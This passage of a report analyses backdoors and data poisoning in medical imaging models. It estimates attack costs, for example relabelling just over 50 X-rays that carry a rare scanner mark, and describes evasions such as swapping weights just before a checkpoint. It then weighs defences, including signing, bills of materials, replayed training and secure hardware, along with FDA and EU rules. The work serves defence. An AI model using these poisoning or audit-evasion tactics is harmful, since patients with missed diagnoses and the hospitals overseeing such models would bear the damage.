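For an intruder who can change the pixels, altering the scan itself is simpler than relying on a tampered model. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues used software to add lung tumours to CT scans and remove real ones, which fooled both radiologists and a diagnostic model. They also intercepted scans inside a working hospital in an authorised test. An altered scan deceives the human reader, whereas a small trigger leaves the tumour visible.

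This is a strong objection to most of the laboratory attacks, which used patterns added by software. A backdoor still has some advantages for an attacker, because a tiny trigger is easier to insert than a convincing tumour and leaves no forged anatomy in the scan for an investigator to find later. But these gains are modest, since the attacker must first tamper with the model and then still break into the hospital.

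### Triggers that need no delivery

An attacker would need access only during training if the trigger already occurs in hospitals. A model could learn to miss disease in scans that carry the mark of a certain scanner, or in patients from a certain group. Abtahi and colleagues describe a radiology scenario in which an insider uses a hospital's PACS to add 250 to 300 poisoned images to a set of one million, so that a pneumonia detector misses the disease in particular groups of patients. Gichoya and others found in 2022 that AI can identify a patient's race from medical images, which supports the assumption that networks can recognise such groups.

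However, 250 images would probably not be enough to target a patient group. Clean training data contains many correctly labelled images from the group, which counteract the false labels, whereas it contains no images with an artificial trigger. Suppose that 10% of the million X-rays come from the targeted group and that 10% of those show pneumonia. The training set then holds 10,000 correctly labelled pneumonia images from the group. If the insider adds 250 more pneumonia images from the group, labelled "normal", only 2.4% of the group's pneumonia images have the wrong label, which will hardly change the trained model's output.

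To make "normal" the more common label, the insider would have to relabel more than 5,000 of the 10,000 images. An attacker could need fewer by mislabelling only faint cases, where each wrong label has more effect. Even so, the number needed grows with the dataset, whereas Souly and colleagues found that it does not for artificial triggers.

Rare marks are a better choice for the attacker. If a scanner's mark appears on 1 X-ray in 1,000, the same training set has about 100 marked pneumonia cases, and the attacker could mislabel most of them by changing just over 50 labels. The pen-mark experiment on skin photographs was similar in that the researchers relabelled every marked benign lesion.

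The harm from a rare mark can still be large. Let N be the number of diseased images in the training set, M the number of diseased patients scanned each year at all the hospitals that use the product, and q the share of both that carry the mark. The attacker must relabel about qN/2 images, and the backdoor then affects about qM patients a year. Each relabelled image therefore affects

qM ÷ (qN/2) = 2M/N patients a year

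If 200 hospitals each take 50,000 X-rays a year and 10% show pneumonia, M, the yearly number of X-rays showing pneumonia, is one million. With N at 100,000, each false label would lead the software to miss about 20 patients a year. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that the network learns the mark perfectly and that the mark is as common in the hospitals as in the training data.

The share q cancels out of the formula but affects detection. The table compares three triggers, using the same million training images and a test set of 10,000 X-rays, a tenth of them with pneumonia.

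| Trigger | Access needed at the hospital | Training images to tamper with | Pneumonia cases with the trigger in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern added by software | Scanner, network or archive | Perhaps a few hundred | None |
| Mark on 1 X-ray in 1,000 | None | Just over 50 | About 1 |
| Patient group, 10% of X-rays | None | More than 5,000 | About 100 |

A manufacturer that split its test results by patient group would immediately see that the model missed most of the pneumonia in one group, but it would almost certainly overlook the scanner's mark. The rare mark therefore seems the most realistic danger of the three, although the attacker needs to control the labels of most marked images. Someone who runs the database would have that control, and a technician at the only hospital that supplied marked scans might, but a single annotator who labels 6% of a randomly divided dataset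 would not.

Abtahi and colleagues also argue that errors in one patient group would resemble known health disparities, so nobody would suspect an attack. That is probably true, but a hospital can stop using a model that fails some of its patients without knowing the cause. The manufacturer needs to know the cause to repair the model, because if it blames ordinary bias and retrains on the same false labels, the fault will return.

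### Comparing the answers of several vendors

Abtahi and colleagues propose a defence called MEDLEY, which two of them helped to develop. A hospital would run products from several vendors, along with older versions of each, on the same scans. Staff would look for unusual patterns of disagreement, such as a sudden rise in one patient group. The idea is that an attacker who has tampered with one vendor's model hasn't tampered with the others. Abtahi and colleagues call these arrangements "unvalidated" and note that nobody has assessed their cost or clinical feasibility.

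The method might work against a backdoor aimed at the 10% patient group. Abtahi and colleagues say that expert radiologists disagree on roughly 3% to 5% of cases. If two products disagreed on 4%, a hospital with 50,000 X-rays a year would normally have 2,000 disagreements, about 200 of them in that group. The backdoor would add as many as 500 more, all in the same group, and staff who sorted the cases by group would almost certainly notice the increase.

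The rare mark would add about five disagreements a year to the 2,000, so a single hospital would be unlikely to notice. Across 200 hospitals, though, it would add about 1,000 to the 400 that marked scans would normally produce. Image files usually record the scanner's model, so an analyst with the combined figures could find the pattern by sorting on that field. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law discourages hospitals from pooling patient records for such a search, though they call the obstacles operational rather than insurmountable. Hospitals could avoid much of the difficulty by sharing only the number of disagreements for each scanner model.

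MEDLEY has a more basic problem with a model that arrives already tampered with. The hospital is supposed to record the rate of disagreement during normal operation and then watch for changes. If the backdoor is present from the first day, its errors become part of that baseline rate. Older versions of the same product won't help if they contain the same backdoor.

Comparing products from different vendors may not reveal tampering. If two companies built their products from the same tampered encoder, both products could give the same wrong answer. To check for a shared encoder, a hospital would need to know which pretrained model each product started from, and manufacturers' public documents seldom include that.

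## Controls that record where a model came from and how it was trained

With good records, a hospital could quickly check whether two vendors' products share an encoder. Developers now have several tools for this, though each can prove only one kind of claim. A hash shows that a file is unchanged, and a signature shows who released it. A bill of materials lists a model's parts. An attestation is a signed statement that ties a file to a process or machine, and a proof of training shows that someone ran an agreed computation.

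A vendor might download a public encoder, send it to a contractor for fine-tuning on the vendor's own X-rays, and ship the result to hospitals. Someone could alter the encoder during the download, or use a stolen hub account to replace it at the source. Some of the vendor's X-rays could already be poisoned, or the contractor could plant a backdoor. Signing, the best-established control, works well against tampering before the encoder reaches the vendor, but it does almost nothing against poisoned X-rays or a dishonest contractor.

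### Signing and checking a model, step by step

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and making a second file with the same number should be infeasible. The hash doesn't show how much a file has changed, so the converted copy of BiomedCLIP that chuhac posted would fail a comparison with Microsoft's file even if every weight were the same. A hash on the download page gives little protection against someone with access to the publisher's account, who can change both the file and the hash.

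Signatures solve that problem with a private key that the publisher keeps away from the hub. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format that an industry group released in June 2025. It works like this:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the release, including the weights and settings.
2. It writes the hashes into a list called a manifest.
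3. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. The vendor's software checks the signature with the matching public key.
5. It hashes the downloaded files and rejects the model if any hash differs from the manifest.

Private keys can leak, so many publishers use Sigstore, a free signing service that needs no long-lived keys. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the publisher's identity to a new key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the vendor's software then checks the certificate and confirms that a public log contains the signature.

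The vendor also has to specify whose signature it expects and which identity provider should confirm that person's identity, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. Anyone can make a valid signature in their own name, so software that accepted any valid signature would accept an attacker's.

Checking a model's hash takes little time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing a language model with about 1.6 billion weights takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. BiomedCLIP's image encoder has about 86 million weights, so hashing it would take less than two seconds at the same rate. Gan and Ghodsi's software, which uses the graphics processor, is up to 269 times faster.

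*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends checking a model right after download and ideally again just before loading it. The second check is meant to catch changes made inside the company after download. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's own models, which a check at download could not have caught. CoSAI also recommends that publishers sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise alter it before release.

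The manifest should cover everything that affects the result. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, which leaves an attacker free to change the surrounding templates and metadata. Signing the whole release and checking all of it when the model runs closes that gap. In an imaging package, the code that prepares the scan and the settings that hold the decision threshold most need this protection, since changing either could produce wrong answers even if the weights are intact.

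In December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer US post-quantum standards (Anthropic, 2026). It would therefore be prudent to use signing tools whose signature scheme can be replaced.

### What a valid signature leaves open

In the vendor's case, checking a signature would reveal whether someone had altered the encoder during the download. It would also reveal a replacement uploaded through a stolen hub account, unless the thief also had the signing key or, with Sigstore, could log in as the publisher. The 655 exposed Hugging Face tokens that Lasso found would have let a stranger change repositories, but a hub token alone doesn't let anyone sign as the owner. This protection works only if the vendor refuses unsigned files, because a thief can delete the signature.

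If a thief gets that far, a publisher that monitors Sigstore's public log can spot signatures it didn't make, according to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*. By then, the vendor may already have built the encoder into a product.

A model trained on poisoned X-rays can still carry a valid signature, and a dishonest contractor can sign a backdoored model as easily as a good one. The vendor then signs the finished product, and a hospital that checks the vendor's signature learns only that the product came from the vendor. The contractor's signature is still useful as evidence, because if someone later finds a backdoor in the signed file, the contractor will have trouble claiming that it delivered a different one.

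Hashes are more useful against the contractor if the contract requires the encoder to stay frozen. Gan and Ghodsi's software can hash each layer separately, so the vendor could compare every encoder layer in the returned model with the original. If they all match, the contractor can only have tampered with the new layers and the code around them. The vendor could then retrain the new layers itself with fairly little computation. However, freezing the encoder also preserves any backdoor already in the public version.

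Converted models need another kind of check, because the original publisher's signature no longer matches the file. One option is to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether outsiders could do this for 198 popular repositories of compressed language models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the software environment to meet their standard. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out details missing from the model's page, such as a compiler setting, and then rebuilt seven of eight files exactly. The obstacle was therefore mostly poor record-keeping, which anyone who converts a medical encoder could avoid by publishing the conversion script and software versions.

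### What a bill of materials records

CycloneDX and SPDX are the main formats for an AI bill of materials. Both began as software inventories and now also cover models and datasets. CycloneDX lists a model as a component with a name, version and licence, and the maker can add file hashes, training datasets and known limitations. SPDX can list a model and a dataset as separate items and record that the model was trained on that dataset. Neither format includes a check that entries are true, so a contractor can leave poisoned images out of the dataset list and still produce a valid file.

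A more ordinary problem is that the entries are often empty. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) generated CycloneDX files for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, using a tool that collects whatever information is on a model's page.

| Entry | Share of files that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
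| Link to source code | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Research paper | 14% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The count of zero probably reflects the tool's limits more than developers' omissions, since it would be strange if none of the 97,940 model pages described the training. Most of the sample also consists of language models. Among the 1,082 image classifiers in the study's breakdown by task, 84% named a dataset, which is more encouraging for medical imaging. However, a dataset's name can't show whether the data has been changed, as a hash can. The description "Chest X-rays from three hospitals" would still be accurate after someone had relabelled 50 of the images.

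The entries that Erfan and colleagues counted don't include separate ones for the hash of the weights or the parent model. Those two would help most in identifying products that share an encoder. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the hashes of two finished products can't show that both started from the same encoder. Each vendor would have to list the hash of the encoder it started from, and a hospital could then compare the lists. If researchers later found a backdoor in a shared encoder, the same lists would show which products to withdraw.

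An attestation can make such entries harder to falsify, depending on who signs it. CoSAI describes a provenance claim as a named party's statement that a model came from a certain process with certain inputs. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that generates and signs a bill of materials during training, including dataset hashes and details of the computing environment. This is better than reconstructing the record afterwards. But the vendor's contractor would be running the tool, so the vendor would need independent evidence that the training happened as described.

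### Making a training run repeatable

Running the training again gives the most direct evidence of how a model was trained. For this to work, the vendor has to fix the starting weights, data, code and settings in advance. The vendor should also choose the order of the images and the random seed, because a contractor who picks the random numbers could use them to hide a backdoor in the model.

Two runs of the same training without tampering usually give slightly different weights on different machines. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums in different ways, and the small differences build up over thousands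 of training steps. A vendor that compared the weights couldn't tell whether a mismatch came from rounding or tampering.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences for a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Their software does every sum in a fixed order on all supported hardware, which makes training somewhat slower. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position. The order of the training data depends only on the seed and the list of data files, however many processors share the work. The researchers published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat a step on one ordinary machine and expect exactly the same result. Repeating the whole run on one such machine isn't feasible, so they hope that many volunteers will each check a part.

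A company could instead pay someone else to repeat the training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) showed how an auditor could do this on a different type of processor, but both sides have to trust the auditor. *Verde* (2025) requires less trust. Two or more trainers run the same job, and if their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation within it, so the referee has to check only a tiny part of the work. The total cost is at least twice that of the job itself, but less than ten times.

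Repeating the contractor's training run is usually inexpensive if the contractor only fine-tuned the model, because fine-tuning an imaging model usually takes much less computation than pretraining one. Pretraining the pathology encoder UNI took about 1,000 processor-hours, which few customers would want to pay for twice, whereas a fine-tuning run might take one processor a day. A contractor hired for its expertise might object to handing over its code, so the contract should cover access to it. The vendor also has to read that code, since a second run will reproduce any backdoor in the agreed recipe.

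### Repeating only part of the run

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) aims to reduce the work of repeating training by checking a random sample of steps. The contractor records every step, saves regular checkpoints and sends the customer a hash that commits the contractor to the whole record. The auditor draws the sample only after the hash has been sent. For each sampled step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it and repeats the training up to that step. The result must match the record exactly.

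If a run has N steps, k of them are dishonest and the auditor picks s at random, the probability of picking at least one dishonest step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 steps and a sample of ten, this gives 41% for ten dishonest steps, 23% for five and only 5% for one.

The contractor may need to tamper with only one step. It could prepare a backdoored model in advance, swap in those weights between two honest steps and train normally from there. Every later step would be correct given the weights it started from. Repeating the steps since the last checkpoint somewhat raises the chance of finding the swap. But with a checkpoint every five steps, a contractor who made the swap just before a checkpoint would have only about a 10% chance of being caught. To have a 95% chance of picking that step directly, the auditor would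 have to sample 190 of the 200 steps, which would save little work compared with repeating the entire run.

Xia and colleagues take most of the sample from training steps with unusual records, such as a sudden change in error. This worked well when the trainer had secretly quadrupled the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. The auditor needed 19 samples for a 90% chance of picking a tampered step, compared with 74 under random sampling. When the trainer had skipped some updates, the method needed 92 samples in two of three runs, so it did worse than random sampling. The contractor also writes the records, so a dishonest one can make them look ordinary.

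In the main test, on a language model with 7 billion weights, the audit correctly rejected a false record in 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Making the training exactly repeatable slowed it by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts. The researchers exactly repeated 2,100 training steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, far larger than most imaging encoders. However, they used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, and the auditor needed the same type of processor and software as the trainer. Nobody has reported the same test on an X-ray classifier. *OVIG* (2026) uses a similar approach but has a committee of auditors do the checking.

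### Secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter, and the hardware can sign a statement identifying the program that ran there. If the contractor ran the entire fine-tuning job in such an area, the vendor would have a statement backed, in effect, by the chip's maker and wouldn't have to rely on the contractor's word.

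Large language models often don't fit in secure hardware. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore run the training on ordinary processors and use the secure hardware only for spot checks. Their system, AFTUNE, divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The contractor saves the values at the edges of each block and sends hashes of those values to the customer. Later, the customer picks some blocks and the secure hardware recomputes them. The customer never sees the weights, which helps when the contractor is fine-tuning its own proprietary model. The researchers report that the system adds little to the training time.

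AFTUNE accepts small rounding differences between the original and the recomputed values. Xia and colleagues object to this sort of tolerance because an attacker could stay within it at each step and gradually shift the model. Their objection is reasonable, though exact matching is slower and works on less hardware.

Imaging models may be small enough to train entirely in protected memory, which would make the spot checks unnecessary. The 86 million weights of BiomedCLIP's image encoder take up about 0.34 gigabytes, and training with a standard method needs about four times that, plus room for the images and intermediate results. A vendor could plausibly ask for the whole run to take place in protected memory, but someone would have to measure how much this slows training. Jin, Zhang and colleagues also leave attacks on the hardware itself out of scope. Assuming that no such attacks occur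 is riskier when the suspected attacker keeps the machine in its own building than when a large cloud company owns it.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered verified delegation, in which the contractor would give the vendor a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training. The vendor could check the proof quickly, without having to trust an auditor or the hardware. In the zero-knowledge version, the vendor would learn nothing else about the weights or data.

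Cryptographic proofs of training have improved since then, but mainly for small networks or small parts of large ones. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives figures for two older systems, VeriML and zkDL. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves only the training of the weights that LoRA adds to a language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the overhead of Kaizen, which proves every training step for an image network called VGG-11, and avoids that overhead by proving something else.

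| System | What it proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriML | Training on one batch | Small network for handwritten digits | 16.7 seconds, for 1.5 seconds of training |
| zkDL | Training on one batch | 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step | Language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
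| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's test score | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

At Kaizen's 15 minutes per training step, proving one pass through the 341,355 cases behind the FDA-cleared chest X-ray system would take 111 days, assuming 32 images per step and therefore about 10,700 steps. Developers normally make several passes, so the method is far from routine use. The LoRA proofs are faster, taking 47 to 87 hours for 10,000 steps, and the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second to check.

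zkLLMPoT covers the much larger model in the last row, but it proves only that a fixed model achieves a certain score on examples that the auditor picks after the trainer can no longer change the weights. This stops a trainer from tuning the model to a known test or substituting another model. Like ordinary validation, however, it can miss backdoors.

A system called ZkAudit could be more useful against poisoned data. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer first proves that they trained the model on a fixed dataset. Auditors can then request the result of any calculation on that dataset without seeing the patients' images. For example, they could ask what share of each scanner's images are labeled "pneumonia".

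In the earlier example of a rare scanner mark, the attacker's false labels would cut the pneumonia rate among the 1,000 marked images from 10% to about 5%. Chance would almost never produce a drop this large, although a scanner in an outpatient clinic could have a low rate for innocent reasons. A vendor that holds the data should probably do this calculation, which requires only a spreadsheet and no cryptography.

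### How each control does against the four attacks

The table applies the controls to the vendor's case. The attacks in transit and through the hub affect the public encoder before the vendor receives it. "Poisoned data" means images already in the vendor's dataset when the vendor fixed the training recipe. Adding images later counts as dishonesty by the contractor.

| Control | Altered in transit | Stolen hub account | Poisoned data | Dishonest contractor |
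|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Caught, if the hash comes from a safe source | Missed, if the thief can change the hash too | Missed | Missed, except for changes to frozen layers |
| Signature | Caught | Caught, unless the thief can also sign as the publisher | Missed | Missed |
| Bill of materials | Missed without a hash check | Missed without a trusted hash | Missed, but helps to trace affected products | Missed |
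| Full retraining by someone else | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the agreed code is clean |
| Sampled replay | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes caught |
| Secure hardware, whole run | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the hardware is secure and the agreed code is clean |
| Proof of training | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the agreed code is clean |

Retraining does not detect the attacks on the encoder because the second run starts from the same tampered file. It also misses poisoned data because both runs learn from the same false labels. Xia and colleagues explicitly treat harmful data that the customer has already approved as out of scope. Only examining the images and labels can help detect such data, and the methods for doing so also have limits.

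No row in the table covers a publisher who is dishonest from the start. A public encoder with a backdoor, a valid signature and a complete bill of materials would pass all of these checks unless someone also repeated the pretraining.

For a small vendor, the sensible combination is probably to verify the encoder's signature, fix the data order and seed, and pay for a second fine-tuning run. Cryptographic proofs are too slow for most such jobs, and a sampled audit saves little when the whole run is short.

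### How many developers use these controls

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI, which calls NGC the first major hub to do so. NVIDIA signs the weights, settings and related files as one unit. But a signature protects only people who check it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking is still a manual step at download. Red Hat ships an add-on that can make a server cluster verify a model before running it. Hospitals would benefit from similar automatic checks, since few have staff who would remember to verify models by hand.

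There seems to be no recent count of signed models on Hugging Face. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) studied the hub and three older software registries, but before the OpenSSF format existed. Most published adoption figures cover language models or hubs as a whole.

Medical collections are harder still to judge, because nobody appears to have published a count of signed models for the MONAI Model Zoo, for pathology encoders or for medical models on Hugging Face. The Model Zoo has only a little over 40 models, so one person could probably check them all for signatures in an afternoon. MONAI users who download models from NGC should find a signature with any that NVIDIA has published there since March 2025.

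## What regulators, sector guidance and contracts require

A vendor has little reason to record where its model came from unless a law or a customer requires it. In the United States, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to companies seeking to sell medical devices that can connect to the internet. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already applies to manufacturers, and the AI Act's security rules will apply to most makers of diagnostic imaging AI from 2 August 2028. US law requires manufacturers to list their software, but it doesn't mention pretrained weights or training data. A hospital has to rely mostly on its contract with the vendor to cover those.

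### Section 524B and the software list

Section 524B took effect in March 2023 and doesn't apply to applications submitted before then. It covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets this definition broadly, counting even a USB port as an ability to connect, so a chest X-ray product that receives scans over a hospital network almost certainly qualifies.

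The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, run processes that provide reasonable assurance of security, issue patches, and supply a software bill of materials (SBOM). These duties fall on whoever submits the application, not on a contractor that trained the model or the publisher of the encoder it started from.

The SBOM doesn't explicitly have to include that encoder. The statute requires "commercial, open-source, and off-the-shelf software components", and the FDA's definition adds custom software. Neither mentions weights or datasets, so a manufacturer that listed PyTorch and MONAI but left out its encoder would probably comply. The guidance offers weak support for including weights, in a footnote citing a NIST definition of software that covers data stored in hardware as well as programs. The footnote explains why programmable chips count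 as software, and is hard to read as a rule about neural networks.

That list would help a hospital find out whether a product contained a version of MONAI with a known file-loading flaw, but not whether the product had started from a tampered encoder. Manufacturers may add the encoder voluntarily. The FDA also wants each component's level of support and end-of-support date, which could be hard to provide for an encoder that a university laboratory posted and never promised to maintain.

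The FDA guidance also recommends that manufacturers analyse threats from the supply chain and assess all third-party software for security risks. It says that the likelihood of a cyberattack can't be estimated from historical data, so manufacturers should assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. By that standard, manufacturers should not leave tampered weights out of the analysis just because nobody has documented a clinical backdoor.

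These are recommendations, and a manufacturer can meet the law in another way, but the duty to control suppliers is binding. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality regulation has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires a manufacturer to make sure that suppliers meet the manufacturer's requirements. This gives a manufacturer good grounds to demand records from a training contractor. But the manufacturer sets most of those requirements, so one that does not ask for a repeatable training run could still comply.

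The recommended security tests wouldn't fill the gap. They include feeding the software malformed inputs, scanning its code and hiring people to try to break in. These might catch an unsafe file loader, but a backdoored network has ordinary code and handles ordinary inputs correctly. The recommendation to preserve the full environment used to build the product is more useful. The FDA wants this so that manufacturers can produce patches quickly, but it would also help someone repeat the training.

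The current guidance dates from February 3, 2026. The FDA issued it under a procedure for minor changes, to align the June 2025 version with the new quality regulation (DLA Piper, 2026).

### Retraining and the FDA's guidance on AI

The FDA gives retraining less scrutiny than it should. When a manufacturer applies to change an authorised device, the agency asks for less security documentation if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. One of its examples is an algorithm change that doesn't alter the architecture, software structure or connectivity. New weights in the same network seem to qualify, even if they come from a different encoder or from training on poisoned X-rays.

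The example makes sense for conventional security, since new weights don't open a network port, but an attacker planting a backdoor would change the weights. The manufacturer would still have to supply an SBOM and report any critical vulnerabilities, but the SBOM could be identical before and after the change. The FDA does say it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, but that would help only after someone had reported a tampered encoder.

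Some retraining doesn't require an application if the FDA has already authorised a predetermined change control plan, like the one for qXR-Detect. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on these plans. The plan is the best place to set rules about data and starting weights, because the FDA may not review each new version.

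A separate draft guidance from January 2025 deals with AI more directly. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), it covers the content of applications and the design, development, deployment and maintenance of AI-enabled devices. The draft lists data poisoning among the threats to these devices. It also calls for manufacturers to state whether they used a pretrained model, which dataset it was trained on and how they obtained it. These details would supply much of the information that the SBOM leaves out.

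But the answers would go to the FDA, and a hospital wouldn't necessarily see them. The final version is on the "B-list" of the FDA's guidance agenda, which covers documents it will publish as resources permit. Even the final version would only recommend disclosure.

### European rules, now and from August 2028

The MDR requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management and information security. They must also set out the IT security measures a hospital needs to run the software. These rules are broad enough to cover a tampered encoder but don't mention one, so a manufacturer and the independent body that certifies its product could both overlook the possibility without ignoring any specific instruction.

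Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the maker must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks on the training data or on pretrained components. Researchers have planted backdoors in imaging models mainly through these two routes.

Most diagnostic imaging AI will count as high-risk, because the Act puts medical devices that need certification by an outside body in that category, and the MDR generally requires such certification for software that informs diagnosis. The rule doesn't apply to these products yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the high-risk duties. The industry federation FEDIL says the date for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027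 to 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS gives the same new date and names medical devices among the products it covers. Stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have a new deadline of 2 December 2027.

Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A product with a backdoored encoder that went on sale in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15(5) for years if its design did not change significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarifies who benefits from this grace period.

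The AI Act will also require the technical file for a high-risk system to describe any third-party pretrained systems, how the manufacturer used or modified them, and where the training data came from. Companies that supply components or services for such a system, including training contractors, will need a written agreement with the manufacturer to provide the necessary information and technical access. The Act exempts suppliers from this requirement if they publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A manufacturer may therefore have no right to demand records from the publisher of a small public encoder.

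As with the FDA's draft, the technical file is mainly for authorities and certifiers. These duties could also change before 2028. Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. If the EU adopts it without adding language on poisoned data and pretrained components to the device rules, the most specific security requirement that either jurisdiction has written might never apply directly to medical imaging.

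### What the Health Sector Coordinating Council tells hospitals to ask for

Contracts can change faster than regulation. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) gives US healthcare organisations questions and sample clauses for buying AI. The Council advises the government on threats to healthcare. Its cybersecurity group has more than 480 member organisations, according to the Council's *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026). Members include hospitals and device makers, and employees of Philips and Boston Scientific helped write the guide. Following the guide is voluntary, but a clause copied from it into a signed contract binds both sides.

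The guide divides the life of a product into seven phases, numbered from 0 to 6:

0. Decide whether the problem needs AI, and how much harm a failure could do.
1. Examine the vendor.
2. Negotiate the contract.
3. Test and install the product, and train staff.
4. Monitor its performance and check updates.
5. Respond to incidents and recover.
6. Retire or replace it.

Phase 0 determines how closely the hospital should examine the software later. The Council rates software that supports a clinician's decision as medium impact, AI-driven triage as high, and autonomous diagnosis without a physician's review as critical. This scale also suits tampering, because a radiologist who reads every scan will catch some of the errors a backdoor causes. If a hospital later lets decision-support software set the order in which scans are read, it should rate the software again.

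Phases 1 and 2 contain the terms that matter most for tampered models.

| Term | What the hospital would get | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI BOM, or equivalent documents | The model's architecture, training data, dependencies and third-party components | The vendor leaves something out or doesn't know it |
| Disclosure of third-party models | An inventory, notice of changes and the right to reject particular subcontractors | A disclosed model contains a backdoor |
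| Control of updates | For example, 30 days' notice, release notes and a trial in a test environment | The hospital's test scans don't contain the trigger |
| Rollback | A return to an earlier version, with the vendor's help | The earlier version has the same backdoor |
| Audit | Inspection of the vendor's facilities, security controls and data handling | The auditor never examines the weights |

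Rollback is the easiest of these measures to overestimate. The guide describes returning to a "known-good" version, which works well when an update has made a model less accurate. It would not help if every version came from the same tampered encoder. The hospital would then have to switch the product off, and the guide tells hospitals to plan for working without the AI.

The guide has 69 AI-specific questions for vendors, including one on protections against data poisoning, one on third-party models, and one on how the vendor validates those models. No question covers the hash of the encoder the product started from. A vendor could truthfully answer "a public pathology encoder" without giving a hospital enough detail to compare two products.

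Some of the sample clauses could even hinder checks for tampering. One forbids the customer to reverse engineer the model or try to extract it. A vendor might argue that this covers a search for hidden triggers, so a hospital that wants to run one should add an exception for security testing. Another clause makes security assessments and performance benchmarks confidential, which could discourage hospitals from comparing how often two vendors' products disagree on scans from each type of scanner. That comparison is one of the few ways to notice a backdoor triggered by a rare scanner mark. The hospital would have a good counterargument, because the guide also says that the hospital owns the product's outputs and any insights derived from them, but it would be better to settle the point before signing.

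The guide's terms on updates have a gap similar to the FDA's. It recommends that vendors get the hospital's approval before an update that changes the model's architecture, security settings, data processing or connections to other systems, but this list doesn't clearly include new weights in an unchanged architecture. The sample wording does require notice of all model modifications and lets the hospital reject updates that fail its tests. Adding "weights and training data" to the list would make clear that those changes also need approval.

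### Hospitals that train their own models

The guide doesn't cover AI that an organisation develops internally, which it says needs a separate framework. It also leaves out research-only AI that touches neither production systems nor patient data. If a hospital downloads a public encoder, fine-tunes it on its own X-rays and uses the result on its wards, the hospital becomes the developer, so the guide's purchasing process doesn't cover the model. There may also be no vendor to question, since the hospital accepted the encoder's licence with a click.

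This gap is unfortunate because such a hospital faces many of the same risks as a manufacturer. It chooses the download, loads the checkpoint and labels the images, perhaps with a much smaller security team. Section 524B is unlikely to help, since its duties begin when someone submits an application to the FDA. Whether the hospital was legally required to submit one depends on what the software does.

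European law is somewhat stricter. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a health institution make devices for its own patients without the usual certification. To use this exemption, the institution must justify why no equivalent product on the market would do, and the device must still meet the general safety requirements, including those on information security.

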